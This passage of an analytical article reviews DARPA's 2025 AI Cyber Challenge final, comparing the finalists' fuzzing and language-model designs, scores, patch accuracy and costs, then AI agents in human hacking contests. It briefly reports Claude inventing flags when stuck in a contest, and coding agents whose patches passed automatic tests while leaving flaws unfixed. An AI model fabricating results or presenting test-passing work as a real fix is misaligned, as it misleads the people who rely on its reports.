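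Of the 48 scored challenges, 32 were delta scans with a six-hour limit and 16 were full scans with a twelve-hour limit. Five more challenges had no harness and did not count towards the score. The organisers planted 63 flaws, mostly handmade imitations of old ones, so that a language model could not just recall the answer from its training data. Eight scored challenges had no planted flaw, and a system could earn points there only by finding a zero-day.

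These budgets bought far more computing power than each finalist had in 2016, which was 1,280 processor cores in total. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), describes a plan to use about 1,500 cores on each full scan and 3,000 on each delta scan.

Buying more language-model work was harder, because suppliers limit how much text a customer can process per minute. Anthropic's standard limits were too low for Atlantis to work on several projects at once, so the organisers negotiated a more than fourfold increase for the contest. Team Atlanta then gave each part of its system a separate allowance so that no single part could use up the whole limit.

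### Atlantis: many independent methods

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. They expected individual methods to fail, so they built Atlantis as separate systems that shared as little as possible.

Three of these systems looked for flaws. Atlantis-C modified C programs heavily as it compiled them, which gave its fuzzers more information but could break the build. Atlantis-Multilang worked on both C and Java programs, changed them very little and relied much more on language models. Atlantis-Java concentrated on calls to security-sensitive functions, such as those that send commands to a database. Atlantis-Multilang ran on every project alongside the system for that project's language, so it could still search a C project if heavy modification broke the build.

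The team gave language models different amounts of freedom in different parts of the system. In some parts, a model only helped an ordinary fuzzer, for instance by suggesting words to insert into inputs. In others, the system used a model's guess about something like the input format as a hint. A wrong hint wasted time but could not produce a false result. The agents with the most freedom explored the code on their own and tried to write inputs that would trigger a flaw.

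A separate manager for each project checked their work. It ran every new proof in a copy of the organisers' environment and, for a delta scan, checked that the proof did not also crash the old version of the project. To avoid sending the same flaw twice, it compared the stack trace, the list of functions active at the moment of the crash, with those of earlier proofs. It submitted the new proof straight away and passed it to the patching system. Once a patch came back and passed its checks, the manager bundled it with the proof.

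Atlantis could write patches without proofs of vulnerability, but after a long debate the team switched this feature off before the final. The team preferred having a crash it could rerun to test each patch.

### Buttercup: language models for the gaps

In its slides, Trail of Bits warns against expecting language models to do things they aren't good at. Its engineers divided Buttercup's work into small steps and used an older tool wherever one worked well. They rebuilt the system almost from scratch after the semifinal but kept this basic design.

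Two standard fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java, did most of the searching. Language models supported them by writing the first inputs for a harness and, later, inputs to reach functions that the fuzzer had barely explored. The models also looked for flaws directly and tried to prove them. This was the most expensive task because the model had to read a lot of code and test possible flaws.

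Models looked up function definitions and callers in an index that conventional analysis tools had built. These tools find such information quickly and reliably, so there was little reason to have a model search through files.

Buttercup also checked whether different crashes came from the same flaw. It discarded crashes with a stack trace it had already seen and grouped crashes with similar traces. Once it had a patch for one group, it tested the patch on the others. If the patch also stopped another group's crashes, Buttercup merged the groups as one flaw, which reduced the risk of submitting duplicate patches.

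The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought a cheaper model was good enough if each step was small and clear. Team Atlanta reached a related conclusion from its own tests, where the small model GPT-4o-mini often outperformed larger ones.

### RoboDuck: agents at the centre

Some of Theori's members had worked on Mayhem, but for AIxCC the company gave AI agents the whole job and kept fuzzing as a backup. Theori (2025) explains that such a system would improve without extra work as language models improved.

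RoboDuck began by gathering reports of possible bugs. The static-analysis tool Infer produced warnings, about 99.9% of which were false alarms under Theori's criteria. Language models also scanned the code, sometimes one function at a time and sometimes several related files together, and flagged anything that looked wrong. This could produce tens of thousands of reports on one project.

RoboDuck next had a language model judge whether each report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and used the probability the model gave to each word as a score. This cost around a tenth of a cent per report. An agent that could browse the code then investigated at most the best-scoring 20%, for about 50 cents each. At these prices, 10,000 reports would cost about $1,010 to process, compared with $5,000 if the agent investigated all of them. However, the filter could discard a real flaw that the first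 model scored badly.

The surviving reports went to agents that tried to write a proof. Three ran in parallel on different language models, and RoboDuck stopped the other two as soon as one succeeded. Each could ask helper agents to explain part of the code, work out the input format or run a debugger. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that a narrow task is easier to complete, and that the main agent sees only the helper's answer, not all the text the helper had to read. Theori also replaced general computer access with a few specialised tools, because an agent might otherwise search all of Linux for the word "main" and receive nine megabytes of results.

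One practice run involved FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program of about 500,000 lines. Infer had tersely warned that a number might grow too large in the code that reads a user's monitor settings. The agent looked up which harness could reach that code and built a connection request, but the program rejected the request before it got there. The debugging helper traced the rejection to a badly encoded identifier near the beginning of the request and provided a correction. After 40 minutes and $4.25 of model use, the agent had a working proof.

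Theori's fuzzers had run for many hours on many cores without finding this flaw. But *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), Theori's account of the run, presents a selection of the company's logs. Theori acknowledges in it that RoboDuck identified the flaw several times but rarely triggered it. Parallel attempts help most with flaws like this, which a system triggers only occasionally.

### The other four systems

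FuzzingBrain, from a team led by Texas A&M University, relied on language models even more than RoboDuck did. It ran 23 fairly simple strategies, and AI had written over 90% of its code. Trail of Bits estimated that direct reasoning by models produced about 90% of its proofs. Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish in 2016, entered Artiphishell, a system with 53 components. One component used language models to write grammars (formal descriptions of valid input) and revise them to reach unexplored code. BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, depended mainly on conventional fuzzing and could combine fixes for several flaws in one "super patch". Lacrosse, an update of a system almost ten years old, coordinated hundreds of fuzzing agents and used language models for tasks such as describing a crash and planning a fix.

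### How fuzzers and language models passed work to each other

Five of the seven teams began the exchange with files they had collected from public fuzzing projects before the contest. Their systems matched these files to the new harnesses, so fuzzing a PDF reader, for example, would start with a set of real PDFs.

In five systems, a language model studied the harness and wrote starting inputs, mostly by writing short Python programs that generated them. A zip file, for example, contains lengths and positions that have to agree with one another. A model that writes the file byte by byte can easily get one wrong, but Python's standard library calculates them correctly.

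When the fuzzer stopped making progress from these inputs, four of the systems showed a model which code the fuzzer had not reached and asked for an input that would reach it. Driller had used symbolic execution for this in 2016. Only Atlantis still used symbolic execution in 2025, and its team had to do substantial engineering to make such tools work on large programs.

Five systems also gave their models' failed attempts to the fuzzer. An agent trying to prove a flaw might produce an input that reached the right function but did not crash it, and the fuzzer could then try thousands of variations on that input. Theori sometimes saw the fuzzer crash the program before the agent did.

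Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also passed information from their fuzzers to their agents. This included which code the fuzzers had covered and inputs that had reached suspicious code without triggering a failure. The agent could then concentrate on causing the failure instead of working out how to reach the code.

This division of labour closely resembles the one in the HaCRS experiment, in which untrained internet users supplied inputs for a fuzzer to vary. Language models can supply much of the same everyday knowledge, along with technical knowledge of file formats that few of those users would have had. They can also work at any hour and on every project at once.

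Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven systems, including Buttercup and Atlantis, had agents for writing proofs directly, although Theori believed that no other team had models do this. The systems differed mainly in how much they depended on these agents.

### Diagnosing, patching and testing

All seven systems repaired flaws with a version of the same loop. The first step was to diagnose the cause, which may be far from where the program crashes. In the cloakroom program, an overlong name might damage another visitor's record, and the program might crash only when it reads that record. A patch to the code that reads the record would stop the crash but leave the missing length check unrepaired. Four systems had a separate agent for diagnosis, and three of those compared several crashing inputs to see what they had in common.

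A model then wrote a change to the code. The usual format for patches includes line numbers, which models often got wrong, so Buttercup prompted the model for the old code and its replacement, and RoboDuck searched the file for the place that best matched the model's patch.

Next, each system compiled the changed project and ran the proof again to see whether it still caused a crash. Every system except BugBuster also ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the system sent the error message back to the model for another attempt. Buttercup had an agent whose only task was to work out why an attempt had failed and what to try next.

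These checks made it slow to run patching agents in parallel. Testing one patch for the web server nginx took Team Atlanta more than ten minutes, so the team limited how many agents it ran and tried to make them as different as possible.

A patch could pass and still leave the flaw in place. Team Atlanta gives the example of a patch to a Java program that catches every error at the point where input arrives, so the proof no longer causes a crash. Several systems therefore tested a finished patch against a larger set of crashing inputs before submitting it, and Artiphishell also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for new ones.

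RoboDuck sometimes started the loop before it had a proof. In a practice run on the database program SQLite, it wrote a patch for a suspected overflow while other agents were still trying to trigger it. When they succeeded, the proof showed that the patch was incomplete, and RoboDuck started again with the proof as a test. Starting early required some extra model use but saved time whenever the first patch was right.

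Finally, the teams had to decide when to submit their patches. Atlantis and Buttercup sent a patch as soon as it passed their checks. Artiphishell held its patches for at least an hour to see which ones overlapped and send as few as possible. In a six-hour challenge with one flaw, waiting an hour lowered the score by 0.75 points, including the effect on the bundle. Under the accuracy formula, three duplicate patches would have lowered it by about as much. Waiting was therefore worthwhile only if it prevented at least three duplicates or gave Artiphishell time to replace a patch that would have failed with one that worked.

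## What the 2025 final showed and what it left untested

On 8 August 2025 DARPA announced that Team Atlanta had won AIxCC, with nearly as many points as the second- and third-placed teams combined. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

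The table below gives the final scores. The other columns come from the submission totals, accuracy rates and spending that Zhang and colleagues published. "Flaws proved" includes both real and planted flaws, and one patch can fix more than one flaw.

| Team (system) | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Share of patches correct | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% | $103,300 |
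| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 |

Trail of Bits gives the same totals for Buttercup, 28 flaws and 19 patches. No system found 54 flaws alone. Even Atlantis proved only 43, some of them real rather than planted. A software project that ran just one of these systems would have had noticeably fewer flaws found and patched than the combined totals suggest.

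### Two sets of percentages

DARPA first reported that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. It later corrected these figures to 86% and 68%. The counts stayed at 54 flaws found and 43 patched, but DARPA now divided them by 63 planted flaws instead of 70.

The missing seven flaws were probably in five challenges that did not count towards the score. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, listed 53 challenges from 28 software projects in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides from the prize-giving. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges from 24 projects. The five unscored challenges came from five projects, but one of these, the encryption library OpenSSL, also supplied a scored challenge, so the other four account for the difference between 24 projects and 28. In its correction, DARPA doesn't mention these challenges and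 says only that the contest administrator had reviewed the number.

The five challenges had no harness to feed in test data, so DARPA treated them as unscored research. That makes 63 the right total for the task DARPA set. But the count of 54 did not change when DARPA removed the seven flaws, so the systems had received no credit for finding any of them. The published results offer little evidence that the systems could start on a project without a person first choosing what to test.

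The teams patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found. DARPA's corrected article incorrectly gives 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that were patched.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), averaging two hours per patch. The improvement is large, but conditions had also become much easier. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls that the semifinal systems ran for one day, with about four hours for each challenge and budgets hundreds of times smaller than in the final. The five semifinal projects included the Linux kernel, in which only lkmidas's team found a flaw. The organisers left the kernel out of the final. A semifinal system also needed its own proof of a flaw before it could submit a patch.

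lkmidas's team scored nothing on one or two semifinal challenges because its system could not build the software. The practice rounds before the final gave every team a chance to remove faults like this. Newer language models presumably helped too, but nobody can separate their effect from the effects of more money, more time and more testing by comparing the two totals.

The Java results suggest that the systems' abilities broadened between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, DARPA credited the systems with 11 patches for C programs and only four for Java. In the final, it reported similar success rates in the two languages.

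### How many real flaws the systems found

At the announcement, DARPA also said the systems had found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. Six of the 18 were in C projects and 12 in Java. All 11 patches were for Java, as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* also reported. Carney's slides show that the systems wrote three of the patches without a proof of the flaw.

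Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, gives a third number, the 27 flaws that engineers working with the fund reproduced. The fund helped report the findings to the software's maintainers.

None of these sources explains the differences. DARPA made its announcement six weeks after the scored round opened, while the organisers were still investigating and reporting the flaws, so the first count was probably incomplete. It can also be hard to decide whether to count related errors as one flaw or several. Zhang and colleagues list three separate integer overflows in a single small program, shadowsocks-libev, and someone else might have counted them as one.

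The larger totals don't necessarily mean more security holes. Most of the Java flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list made a program run out of memory or stack space. The Apache POI project, whose Java library reads Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so findings of this kind did not count as security problems there, according to Woeste. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found one of the 27, and some projects had fixed their flaws before the engineers reproduced them.

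Even so, these findings show that the systems could detect flaws the organisers had not planted. Every team found at least one real flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found another 83 in open-source software by March 2026.

### Why Team Atlanta won by so much

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability mattered more than technical ability. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Atlantis was already ahead late in the second phase, but it gained most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working. Buttercup showed no activity after the third phase, and RoboDuck showed none after the fourth.

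Mayhem also broke down halfway through the 2016 final but still won, because its programs kept earning points while it was idle. In AIxCC, a system earned no points while it was down.

The Java results allow a fairer comparison, because the organisers released all but one of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Atlantis scored 122.1 points on Java and RoboDuck 106.3, a lead of 15%, compared with 86% in the whole contest. RoboDuck earned more points than Atlantis for finding Java flaws (31.6 against 27.0). However, a failure of its own kept Atlantis from working on any of the Apache POI challenges, so 15% probably understates its advantage on Java.

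Simple faults held back other systems as well. BugBuster proved 41 flaws, almost as many as Atlantis, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches left it with only three correct patches. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of computing resources and crashed.

Team Atlanta also spent the most, about 2.6 times as much as Trail of Bits. Part of that difference comes from reliability, since a system that has stopped working spends little. Spending can't fully explain the scores, because FuzzingBrain cost nearly twice as much to run as Buttercup and scored 30% less.

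Penalties for wrong submissions decided second place. Without them, Theori would have scored about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. Theori lost 16.3 points to penalties and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori came third and received $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

Theori's 43 wrong patches were concentrated in one or two challenges, which hurt its score more than if they had been spread out, because the scoring formula applied to each challenge separately. The formula deducted little for a few errors, so Theori had reason to think that guessing carried little risk. Suppose a system makes three correct submissions in every challenge. One wrong submission in each of 27 challenges would lower its score by 0.4%, but making all 27 errors in the same challenge would lose it 66% of its points there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck was writing patches in parallel without checking well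 enough for duplicates.

Similarly, Carney said in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), an episode of the agency's podcast, that the scoreboard accurately recorded the contest but not what the systems could do. Which of the two matters depends on how people intend to use the systems. A system that has to run unattended for a week must not crash on the third day, but a crash may cause only a few minutes' delay if an engineer is there to restart it.

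### What a plain fuzzer could find

To judge how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on all 63. They gave it 16 processor cores for each harness and up to six hours, repeated the test three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. The fuzzer found 34 flaws, or 54%. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java.

The researchers had made the fuzzer's job easier by running it only on harnesses that could reach a flaw. In the contest, a system had to divide its computers among as many as 55 harnesses for one project, without knowing which could reach a flaw. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find, including most of those in Wireshark, to test how well the systems could patch flaws and recognise duplicates.

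Still, the result shows that the contest didn't depend mainly on exceptionally difficult searches. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic methods would have finished in the top three. Similarly, BugBuster relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and earned more points for finding flaws than any system except Atlantis.

Language models seem to have made the biggest difference with the flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. The contest systems found 22 of these, 14 of them in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system could identify which lines had changed and analyze how to reach them.

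Some of the 22 required input in a special form. One flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, could be reached only through data compressed with zlib. A fuzzer that changes compressed data at random usually just damages the file, but a language model can write the harmful data first and then compress it with a line of Python.

Every team used fuzzing, and few had made major improvements to their fuzzers without language models, so Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of the gain. FuzzingBrain is good evidence for this because it relied entirely on language models apart from ordinary parallel fuzzing, and it proved several flaws that the plain fuzzer could not.

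Together, the contest systems found 32 of the 34 flaws that the plain fuzzer could reach, but individual systems missed many of them for mundane reasons. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about 455 megabytes each and filled some systems' disks. One flaw in systemd, a set of programs that starts and manages Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, so a proof of this flaw would have counted, but systems that tested theirs only once discarded it. Five overflows in shadowsocks-libev were so close together in one function that several systems mistook them for the same flaw.

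### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple patching agents on the 63 flaws: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a basic agent built for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. For every flaw, each agent received a working proof and a crash report and had three runs. The researchers checked automatically whether each patched program could be built, no longer crashed on the proof and passed its tests. Two reviewers then examined the patches independently.

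| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed automatic tests | Flaws with a patch that reviewers accepted | Share that passed but was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 46% |

On the automatic tests alone, both agents would have seemed to repair more than 80% of the flaws. In reality, each repaired about half.

One of the wrong patches was for Commons Compress, a Java library that packs and unpacks archives. The planted flaw involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another file. A malicious archive could use such a link to reach outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. A correct patch would check where each link led and reject any that left the folder. The agent's patch instead replaced every relative link, such as "the file next to this one", with the file's full address on that computer. This blocked the attack and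 passed the tests, but if the user later moved the folder, its links would still point to the old location.

The agents also made other kinds of mistakes. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, they often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the reason it never stopped. In Mongoose, a networking library, the crash reports listed source files that the build didn't use, so the agents repaired the wrong copy. One patch for systemd stopped the crash by deleting an instruction that released memory, so the program would slowly use up memory.

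The better contest systems made fewer errors. About 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong. All 11 of Artiphishell's were correct, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to its strict checks and partly to which flaws it happened to patch. But RoboDuck got 68% of its patches wrong, and FuzzingBrain 77%.

These error rates aren't directly comparable with those of the simple agents. The laboratory figures count flaws for which no passing patch was right, while the contest figures count individual submissions, including some that failed automatic tests. The simple agents also attempted all 63 flaws, whereas the contest systems mostly patched flaws they had found, which may have been easier to repair. Some contest systems also used newer models. But the contest systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent could, so the extra engineering probably helped.

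The more accurate systems tested a patch on more than one proof, fuzzed the patched program, or had a model review earlier attempts. The organisers still relied on people for the final verdict.

Checking the patches was expensive even in the laboratory. The two simple agents together used $341 of model time to write them, and the reviewers needed two person-weeks to judge the results. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, their time would have cost $8,000, more than 20 times as much.

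### Flaws that no system solved

No contest system found the remaining nine planted flaws. The plain fuzzer had found two of them, which leaves seven that defeated both.

Two of the unsolved flaws were in the file-transfer tool curl, and reaching them required exact calculations. For one, the input had to be encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, and then converted to text with a standard encoding. Language models tend to make mistakes when they work through such calculations themselves, and a single wrong character ruins the input. A person would usually write a short program to do the encryption. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend having the models use tools to check each step.

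One PDFBox harness could reach six planted flaws, each of which made the program run for too long or use too much memory. The flaw that was easiest to trigger stopped the program before a fuzzer could reach some of the others. A person could repair that flaw and continue searching, but no contest system repaired flaws during its own search. Timeouts also reveal little about where a program went wrong, so even a system that triggered two of them would have struggled to tell them apart.

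Contest systems found a further 11 planted flaws but patched none of them. Some of these failures had little to do with how hard the flaw was to repair. In one Wireshark challenge, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw and used most of that time building the software. One of its own patching agents repaired the same flaw in the laboratory. In all, the simple agents repaired nine flaws that no contest system repaired.

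The hardest repairs were mostly in Java. Neither the contest systems nor the simple agents produced a valid patch for seven Java flaws, four of them endless loops. Endless loops are hard to repair because the system has to work out what the code was supposed to do. By contrast, memory errors in C typically come with a report that points to a particular line, and many need only an added length check.

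The systems also had trouble recognising false alarms. They received 13 reports from static-analysis tools, eight of them valid. BugBuster did best, but it classified only ten correctly, two more than it would have by accepting every report.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA announced that the systems had cost about $152 per competition task. It compared this with bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* described the figure as $152 "per fix".

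Carney's slides define the $152 figure as the cost of one successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a static-analysis report or a bundle linking several of these, so it is not the cost of a fix. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models. Dividing this by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, far more than the systems could have achieved by finding and patching a few dozen flaws each.

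Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 431 correct submissions after duplicates are removed: 203 proofs, 99 patches, 38 verdicts and 91 bundles. On that count, each correct submission cost about $830 on average.

DARPA has not published how it calculated its figure, but it probably counted duplicate proofs. The rules did not penalise duplicates, and the systems produced many. Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of one flaw would account for about half of the 2,360. After the first, those proofs were of almost no use, but each would have lowered the average cost.

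Dividing the total spending by the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates what a customer would pay, because seven teams were searching the same code and often patched the same flaws. Dividing the spending by the 99 correct patches gives about $3,600 per patch. The average per patch was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta.

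All these figures include the cost of finding the flaws and of searching code where the system found nothing, as a customer's bill would. They exclude the cost of the reviewers who checked the patches and the $2 million each finalist received to develop its system, so $152 was not the full cost of the results. The development money does not have to be spent again each time someone runs a system.

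Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* estimates that people spend six to 40 hours of engineering work on each flaw. At the same assumed rate of $100 an hour, that is $600 to $4,000. The three best systems' costs per correct patch fall inside this range, so the contest did not clearly show that the systems were cheaper than people. The comparison is rough because the estimate for people may not include finding the flaw, and the price of using language models can fall quickly.

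### No human team played

DARPA's argument that the systems are fast relies on a similar comparison. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office behind the contest, called 45 minutes per patch "game changing" on the agency's podcast. At the prize-giving, according to CyberScoop, the deputy US health secretary Jim O'Neill said that patching a flaw in health care takes 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries.

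Those figures include the time to install a patch, which AIxCC did not test. O'Neill explained that hospitals run around the clock and can't just restart their equipment. The six to 40 hours of engineering work are a better comparison, and the 45-minute average is still eight to 53 times faster. But that average can include only patches that a system submitted, so it leaves out the 20 planted flaws that no system patched. DARPA also didn't say whether it started the clock when a challenge opened or when the system found the flaw.

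Bug bounties are also a poor measure of human ability. A company sets a bounty largely by how much damage the flaw could do, and it usually pays for finding the flaw but not for repairing it. The amount does not show how many hours the finder worked, or how many other people searched the same program and earned nothing. No company had offered a bounty for the planted flaws, so nobody knows what they would have been worth.

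DARPA could have compared the systems directly with human experts by giving several expert teams the same 48 challenges, with the same deadlines and $135,000 each for computing and language models. The teams would have brought their own fuzzers and AI agents and could have divided the work as they liked. The organisers already had referees and hidden tests that would have worked equally well for human submissions.

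Skilled human teams would have had some clear advantages. They could have restarted a crashed system, written a script for the encryption in curl, or repaired one PDFBox flaw to get at the next. They could also have used the finalists' own systems if the organisers had allowed it. The machines' advantage would have been greatest in the busiest phases, when several projects were open at once and a small team could not have read all the code. FuzzingBrain scored less than five minutes into one task, before most people would have found their way around the project. The results don't show whose advantages would have mattered more.

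Zhang and colleagues suggest another useful addition, simple systems entered by the organisers. A fuzzer combined with an ordinary coding agent could have served as a baseline, much as the score for doing nothing did in 2016. If a human team had also competed, the organisers could have seen how much both the people and the elaborate systems improved on tools that anyone could set up.

DARPA has a better argument that doesn't depend on beating experts. Its director, Stephen Winchell, described the amount of vulnerable old software as a problem "beyond human scale", and the agency pointed out that current methods rely on a limited workforce. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that other software depends on, and many projects have no security specialist. If an automated system doesn't look for flaws in such a project, perhaps nobody will. A system that finds half of them is useful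 even if a good human team would have found more, provided someone has time to check its patches.

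## AI agents against human teams in 2025 and 2026

No human team played in the AIxCC final, but AI agents competed against human teams in many other contests in 2025 and 2026. Most were puzzle contests, and a few were live contests against human attackers or rival teams. Models improved so quickly that the date of each result matters. Even the latest results, from August 2026, predate the strongest models available at the end of that year.

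### Thirteen tasks in the first hour

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025. Anthropic doesn't say which versions it used, but all of them are far behind current models. A researcher usually started Claude and left it to work, using tools to read tasks and submit answers, though staff could try new instructions during a contest.

| Contest | When (2025) | Human opponents | Claude's result |
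|---|---|---|---|
| Western college defence qualifier | 8 February, 8 hours | College teams | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF | 7–17 March | Mainly high-school students | 32 of 41 tasks, 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs Humans | 14–16 March | Anyone, from casual players to professionals | 19 of 20 tasks, 30th of 161 |
| Western college defence regional | From 28 March, 16 hours over two days | College teams that had qualified | 6th of 9 |
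| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Advanced players | No tasks |
| DEF CON qualifier | 12–14 April | Teams competing for a place in the final | No tasks |
| Airbnb's contest | 24–26 June | About 180 technology-company teams of up to five | 15 of 30 tasks, 39th |

In Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 of the 30 tasks within an hour and was in 4th place. It solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th.

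The most likely explanation is that Claude could solve about half the tasks and finished most of those in the first hour. At twice the speed, it would have reached 13 tasks in half an hour but probably still ended with about 15, because speed helped only while there were tasks left that it could solve.

In PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier there were no such tasks. Claude made many attempts at PlaidCTF and solved nothing, although about 70% of the teams that entered did no better. According to DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), the summary of a talk by Anthropic's Keane Lucas, Claude made up flags when it got stuck. (In a puzzle contest, a flag is a hidden piece of text that proves a player has solved the task.)

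### The task that no agent solved

The AI vs Humans contest in March 2025 shows more clearly how fast agents were compared with good players. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems' hacking abilities, ran it with Hack The Box, a company that hosts online hacking exercises. The contest lasted 48 hours and had 20 tasks, and the agents worked without human help. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered, and that 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one task.

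To make things easier for the agents, the organisers chose only tasks that an agent could solve without contacting another computer, in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). They also set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's earlier agents would solve about half. The new agents did much better. Four of the seven solved 19 tasks, and the best, called CAI, came 20th.

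Every agent failed on the same task. According to Anthropic, about 14% of the human teams solved it. That would be about 21 teams, close to the 19 that finished ahead of CAI, so this task probably accounts for most of the human lead. Speed broke ties between teams that had solved the same number of tasks, so a faster agent could overtake other agents but not a team that had solved all 20.

Claude's late start supports this. An Anthropic researcher launched it 32 minutes late, and Anthropic calculated that if it had started on time, it would have come first among the AI teams but only 22nd overall.

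The fastest people also kept up with the agents. If Claude had started on time, it would have been roughly level with the fastest human team for the first 17 minutes. Several fast players told Palisade they had years of experience and recognised the standard techniques the tasks required. Such people are rare, though, and most human teams were slower than most of the agents.

The builders of CAI spent about 500 hours on it. Palisade gave Claude Code instructions for hacking tasks and finished one place behind CAI. The extra engineering seems to have made little difference in this contest, but it may have mattered more a week later in Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day Hack The Box contest with 62 tasks, where CAI solved 20 and Claude Code solved five. About two-thirds of the tasks required connecting to other computers, which Palisade's set-up was not designed to do.

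CAI's 859th place put it in the top 10% of the 8,129 human teams that registered. But more than half of those teams solved nothing, and among those that solved at least one task, CAI was only in about the top 21%. Petrov and Volkov estimated that agents could solve about half of the tasks that took a typical participant an hour. Their estimate is for the agents of March 2025 and is now badly out of date.

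### What AI added to human teams

In November 2025 Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour puzzle contest with 36 tasks. It compared teams using AI agents under human supervision with teams registered as human-only. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one task.

Across the whole field, the solve rate of AI-assisted teams was 3.2 times that of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was 1.69. The best human-only team solved all 36 tasks, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. That AI-assisted team missed four tasks, three of which no other AI-assisted team solved either.

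Speed followed the opposite pattern. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than the best human-only teams, but across all teams that solved something, those with AI were slightly slower. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, reports that some of the weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower, and suggests that they followed their agents into repetitive or useless work. Skilled players could tell when an agent was stuck and redirect it.

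These patterns are consistent if AI helps beginners and experts differently. A beginner with an agent can solve tasks they otherwise couldn't, so they solve more, though this may take a long time. An expert could have solved many of the same tasks anyway, so the agent mainly saves them time.

The comparison between the best teams is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human-only group was eight times as large and so had many more chances to include an exceptional team. Even if the two groups had been equally good, the best team would have been human-only about 89% of the time. The figure for the top 5% is also limited evidence, because it depends on just six AI-assisted teams.

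Shapira gives solve rates of 27% and 16% for the top AI-assisted and human-only teams, which produce the ratio of 1.69. Both rates are surprisingly low for groups whose best teams solved 32 and 36 of the 36 tasks, so Hack The Box may have measured something other than the share of tasks each team solved.

The 3.2-fold advantage is also hard to interpret because teams chose whether to use AI. About 73% of AI-assisted teams solved at least one task, compared with 46% of the others. If the solve rates are averages over all these teams, the advantage among teams that solved something was only about twofold. Some of the difference may come from casual human players who gave up early, while people willing to set up an agent were probably more committed. But AI may also have helped some teams get their first solution, so the twofold figure could understate its effect.

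AI helped most on medium-difficulty tasks and less on the hardest. Its advantage was largest in secure coding and blockchain, and smallest in general coding and reverse engineering, where the best teams in both groups were nearly equal.

Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these conclusions, though that doesn't make the results wrong. It provides exercises for security staff, and its report recommends continued investment in realistic training so that senior staff keep their lead on hard problems.

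### Agents among the strongest teams

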